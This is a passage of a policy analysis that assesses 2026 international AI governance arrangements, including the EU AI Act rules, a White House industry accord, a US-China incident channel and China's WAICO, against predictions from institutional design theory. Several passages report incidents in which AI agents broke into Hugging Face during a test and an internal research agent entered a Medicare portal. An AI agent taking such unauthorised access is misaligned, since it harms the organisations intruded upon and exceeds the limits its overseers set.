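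It is too early to say whether either panel changes what governments or developers do. Environmental regimes rarely succeeded without a good understanding of the problem, which is a reason to fund such panels. But the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment barely responded to better information until it was very precise, and no estimate of AI risk is nearly that precise.

### A network for common tests

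If two institutes test the same model in different ways, nobody can compare their results. This is a coordination problem, like choosing a format for incident reports, so solving it should take staff and meetings, not penalties. Members should also have little reason to leave.

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together the government bodies that test AI models. Several members then jointly tested the same models and compared methods. In 2025 the new Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The network later also changed its name, to one that refers to measurement and evaluation, and the United States remained a member. Its continued membership fits the prediction, because American testers can use comparable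 results whatever their government thinks of regulation.

The network's membership fits the prediction less well. A shared method usually becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the network would be expected to welcome everyone, but China is not a member. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) codes fifteen AI governance bodies and documents by whom they admit, how they are organized and what they emphasize. The network had the narrowest membership of the fifteen, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 (a club) to 1 (open to every state).

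Secrecy could explain this, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon also reveals which knowledge matters for building one. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November 2026 that he expected to exchange testing practices with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials therefore seem willing to discuss testing with China elsewhere.

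Common methods also do not solve the harder problem, which is that the network cannot make a developer submit a model for testing. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has hundreds of millions of people whom a foreign AI system could harm, but few frontier developers. Because it is mostly the recipient of a transboundary externality, the category predicts that it will set conditions for access to its market.

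Developers will probably accept those conditions as long as their profit from European customers exceeds the cost of compliance, and withdraw from Europe if it doesn't. How much the rules protect people elsewhere depends on what they require. A developer that fixes a dangerous flaw to pass a European test will probably fix it for everyone, because it has little reason to maintain a flawed version for other markets. If Europe instead forbids a feature, the developer can turn it off only for Europeans.

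The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and largely match this design. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

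OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers. The law also applies to companies that did not sign, but the Commission will find it harder to know what they are doing.

The 2026 incidents exposed a gap in control over sales, since a developer can cause this kind of harm before it has anything to sell. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although signatories to the code are also asked to manage risks during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and the one that entered the Medicare portal was an internal research agent.

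### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is a single page and voluntary. Each company promises four things:

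- controls on its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the rest

If the companies face a collaboration problem, such an accord needs penalties. Even if they face only an assurance problem, the auditors should use comparable methods and tell somebody outside the company what they find.

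The accord does neither. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The auditors report to the company's own board committee, so a developer's rivals will probably never learn what the auditors found, and even a good audit does little to discourage racing.

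The accord is better suited to a simpler problem, in which a company wants to avoid accidents that would hurt it. An internal team with enough authority might have acted on the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach. The categories therefore predict that the signatories will carry out the less burdensome parts of the accord and that it will do little to slow the race between them.

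The companies have not yet had to do anything that would test this prediction. They met administration officials on 3 December and agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board's review of compliance by the January date.

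Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that, under the accord, laws or regulations could later incorporate its measures. This could be the accord's main value, since legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. States made nuclear safety rules binding in much the same way. But even if a law copied the accord word for word, companies still couldn't see whether their rivals were holding back.

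### The US-China incident channel

Suppose an American company's agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. If China discovers the intrusion and takes it for an attack, China's retaliation will cause the United States a loss of 20. If American officials warn China first, the United States loses only 5, in embarrassment and compensation. The expected loss from staying silent is 20 multiplied by the chance that China finds out, so warning China is better when that chance is above 25%.

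Above 25%, both governments want the warning sent, and the channel needs almost no enforcement. Below 25%, the American government has a reason to stay quiet, and the situation becomes an upstream/downstream problem. The categories therefore predict that rivals will agree on a channel fairly easily and use it for incidents the other side would probably notice anyway, but use it much less for incidents like the Medicare breach, which the victim might never have discovered.

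Reaching an agreement was indeed fairly easy. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents met in Washington and agreed on a channel for incidents.

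The United States and China did not even need a common name for the subject. The American text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents".

The agreement also lasted through a dispute over access to chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to jointly guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This supports the prediction that rivals can keep warnings separate from the things they compete over.

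The Shenzhen meeting also produced two broader promises. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has said what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Both promises resemble the shared minimums that states agree on when they disagree about values, and like those minimums, they may change little.

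Running the channel will be harder than announcing it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, or it will have nothing to pass on. He says the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be to warrant an alert, and probably assign technical staff to the work. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

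A working hotline also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Each government would need to promise beforehand to answer, and to keep that promise during a dispute.

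### China's new organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to narrow the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Poorer countries lack chips, trained people and access to the best models. These are mostly private or club goods, so an organization needs a donor to spread them.

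The number of members an organization can serve depends on what it distributes. A computing budget of 100 gives 20 members 5 each, but gives 100 members only 1 each. Training courses and open-weight models can be copied, so each member's share does not shrink as more join. An organization open to everyone should therefore mostly distribute things that can be copied, unless one member is willing to spend heavily. Ho and colleagues point to two further obstacles. Models that help poorer countries can also help attackers, and countries without infrastructure and education may be unable to make much use of the models.

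Guey and colleagues describe WAICO's proposed design as open to any sovereign state, without a test of shared values, and focused on development. No multilateral body already operating combined all three features. Guey and colleagues score fifteen cases, four of which are relevant here. They give each body an orientation score, which adds its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. They also give one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

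| | Who may join | Orientation | Formalization (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 5 |
| Testing network | States that share certain values | −1.0 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |

None of the eight Western-led bodies in Guey and colleagues' sample got the top score for attention to development, so WAICO's founders have found a real gap. But the study scored WAICO from a founding statement and several other bodies from negotiated legal texts. Founding statements tend to be broader, so the finished organization may look less distinctive. In June 2026, WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but had not said who would fund it or how it would make decisions. Until it does, nobody can test the prediction about what it will distribute.

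### How the predictions did

| Arrangement | Problem | Predicted design | Record to early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panels | Collective good, best shot | One summary, paid for by a keen government | Britain supports one, and the UN added another | Supported on funding, contradicted on number |
| Testing network | Coordination | Shared methods, no penalties, open membership | Joint tests; the US stayed; China is outside | Supported, except on membership |
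| EU rules for general-purpose models | Transboundary externality | Duties as a condition of market access | Most large US developers signed the code; fines possible since August | Supported on design; effect not yet clear |
| White House accord | Assurance or collaboration | Comparable audits that rivals can learn from, perhaps penalties | Each company hires its own auditor by 31 December | Contradicted on design; effect not yet clear |
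| US-China channel | Assurance, partly upstream/downstream | Inexpensive warnings with little enforcement | Agreed, with no public thresholds or staff | Supported on agreement; operation not yet clear |
| WAICO | Access to private and club goods | A donor, and mostly things that can be copied | Open to all, with no stated budget in June | Cannot be judged yet |

The categories best predicted what governments would agree to. None of their predictions about effectiveness has been confirmed yet, because none of the six arrangements has a long enough record. Even the successful predictions are weak evidence, since Mitchell's warning about endogeneity applies. Governments could easily set up a testing network because comparing methods was easy, so the network's survival does not show that the same design would work for limits on training.

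A simpler account, based on the interests of the two leading countries, predicts much of the same record. A country that is ahead in AI would want to avoid rules that bind its companies and would resist bodies in which others can outvote it. A country that is behind would want access to the technology and would prefer bodies in which a majority decides. Both would want to avoid an accidental clash. These interests alone were enough to predict the American vote against the UN panel, the voluntary accord, WAICO's open membership and the incident channel.

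For the channel, the two accounts hardly conflict, because an assurance problem is one pattern of interests. For WAICO, the simpler account does better. The UN is already open to all and has a development agenda, so a need for access does not explain why China wants another organization. Guey and colleagues explain China's move as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. China's foreign ministry still wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

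The accord is the clearest evidence for the simpler account. Koremenos and colleagues expect more centralized institutions where the parties are tempted to cheat. The accord addresses the strongest temptation of the six, but it would score only about 2 points on Guey and colleagues' scale, for a public text and a defined membership. A government that wants its companies to keep their lead has a reason to ask no more of them. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

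American and Chinese interests explain less about the other arrangements. They do not explain why Britain would pay for a report that everyone can read, and they explain little about the European rules. Those rules have a simple explanation of their own, which is that the EU already requires products from toys to medical devices to meet safety rules before they can be sold there. The testing network is the best case for the categories. One might have expected a government suspicious of both AI safety and foreign regulators to leave the network, but it stayed. It gave up almost nothing by staying, which a sceptic could count against the example, but coordination problems are easy because cooperation requires so little sacrifice.

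### A joint safety laboratory

The categories can also help assess proposed institutions. Ho and colleagues describe four institutional models. One, which they compare to CERN, is an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced AI models so that they could work on safety together. The paper's eleven authors include Bengio and Duncan Snidal, who helped write the rational design conjectures.

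The joint laboratory fits a best-shot collective good that is too expensive for one state, but a lack of money may not be what holds safety research back. Ho and colleagues name two main difficulties, getting access to the models and drawing researchers away from frontier developers. These are connected, because researchers who leave a developer may lose access to its models. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer produces 10 useful results a year and the company publishes 5. The joint laboratory would publish everything she produced. If she produced only 4 results there because she had no access to the newest models, the world would get one fewer result a year than before. With full access, it would get all 10.

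An AI safety laboratory would study models that belong to private companies, a difficulty CERN did not face because the particles it studies have no owner. The laboratory could use open-weight models, which would be good enough for many projects, but not for studying a danger that first appears in a new closed model. It could also build its own frontier models, but this would be very expensive and would make it another competitor in the AI race.

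Governments could instead require developers by law to provide access. Developers would resist because a shared laboratory full of foreign researchers is an obvious target for spies, and their host governments would probably side with them. In their summary of the options, Ho and colleagues say that safety research may help to ensure safe development but would not manage geopolitical rivalry. The laboratory would be useful if good safety methods were lacking, but would do little if developers already had them and found them too slow to use.

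### Certified regulators and trade measures

Robert Trager, another of Ho's co-authors, led a separate proposal in 2023. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposed an international organization that would set minimum standards, check whether each country's regulator enforced them, and certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Aviation already has a similar system. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries with poor supervision.

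This design fits a weakest-link problem in which the weakest contributor is unwilling to do more, and a collaboration problem in which penalties have to change the payoffs. Because inspectors would examine regulators, they would see less of what goes on inside companies, and governments would risk exposing fewer secrets. The design also suits countries that fear harm from abroad, because they could use their combined markets as leverage instead of bargaining individually.

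The success of a certification scheme that shuts non-members out of members' markets depends on who joins first. Suppose a country saves 5 by leaving its developers unregulated, and selling AI products to the whole world is worth 10 to it. If certified countries make up 80% of the world market, the country loses 8 by staying out, so it joins. If the United States and China both stay out and certified countries make up only 40%, it loses 4, so it doesn't join. In this example, joining is worthwhile only when certified countries make up more than half the market. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on linking trade to a collective good is consistent with this, since groups did better when they required a large enough majority before starting.

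The threat to withhold chips has less force against China because the United States already withholds the best ones for other reasons. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, according to WGCU. A country that cannot buy the best chips loses nothing by failing certification. To give China a reason to qualify, the United States would have to offer chips that it now refuses to sell. Chinese demand may also be falling. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the H200 chips they were still allowed to buy, as they tried to develop their own.

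Certification would also be awkward for the United States, because an inspector examining how it regulates frontier developers would currently find a voluntary accord in which the companies choose their own auditors. Unless American law changes first, the proposal therefore has better prospects among middle-sized markets that want to influence American developers than as a deal between the two leading powers.

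### Overlapping institutions

Some scholars think it is a mistake to assess institutions one at a time. They use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none in charge of the others. A state that dislikes one institution can turn to another, so the effect of any single design depends on the alternatives. Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geith and colleagues that coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found them concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialized.

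The 2026 record supports this view. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel but talks directly to China, which also promotes the UN and is building WAICO. The arrangements also depend on one another. Triolo argued that the incident channel cannot work without domestic reporting rules. Europe already has some, and a developer that has to report an incident to the EU gains less by hiding it from the US government.

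Scholars disagree about whether such overlap helps. Guey and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Cihon and others, which found that fragmentation has drawbacks but also lets competing bodies experiment and adapt. The categories help predict which effect will probably dominate. A second scientific panel mostly costs money, because the better of the two summaries is still available to everyone. A second body that sets limits on dangerous releases is more harmful if developers can choose which body to obey, since the most reckless will pick the lighter rules and everyone will bear the risk.

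### Rivalry

Another objection is that rivalry between the United States and China leaves little for designers to do. Leicht's criticism of advocates who see only a coordination problem supports this objection, because governments tempted to defect will back a body only as long as it requires nothing difficult of them. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

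Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 limits what their developers may train or release, which is what Leicht and McGuire would expect. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also described the improvement in relations as fragile, pointing to the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal.

But a narrow agreement still has to be designed well. The channel could fail if its thresholds are vague or if officials fear that a warning will expose a company's secrets. Triolo thinks its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. McGuire himself accepts that the talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. The Cold War rules on military exercises were similarly narrow when they began in 1975, and they didn't include inspections until 1986. AI developers may move too fast for governments to take that long.

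### Waiting for a crisis

Others expect lasting rules only after a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. Countries adopted the treaties on notification and assistance after nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl.

Events in 2026 fit this view in part. Trump had long insisted that regulation would help China win the race. When he announced joint guardrails in November, he said super intelligence "may be too super". He was under pressure at the time over growing technology outages, according to WGCU. But he and Xi had agreed to start the dialogue in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The warning at that point was Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because hackers might exploit it. Fear of an accident can apparently start talks before one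 happens, even if it has not yet produced binding rules.

Agreements made in response to a crisis also tend to be poorly designed. The treaties that followed Chernobyl left out prevention. With AI, the first disaster could be too large to learn from, or it could destroy the trust that an agreement needs if one country blames the other.

Design work done before a crisis is still useful after one. Governments could finish the two Chernobyl treaties in five months partly because negotiators could draw on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. If American and Chinese officials agree now on which incidents to report and who will answer when the other government calls, those terms are likely to shape whatever rules their governments adopt after a serious accident.
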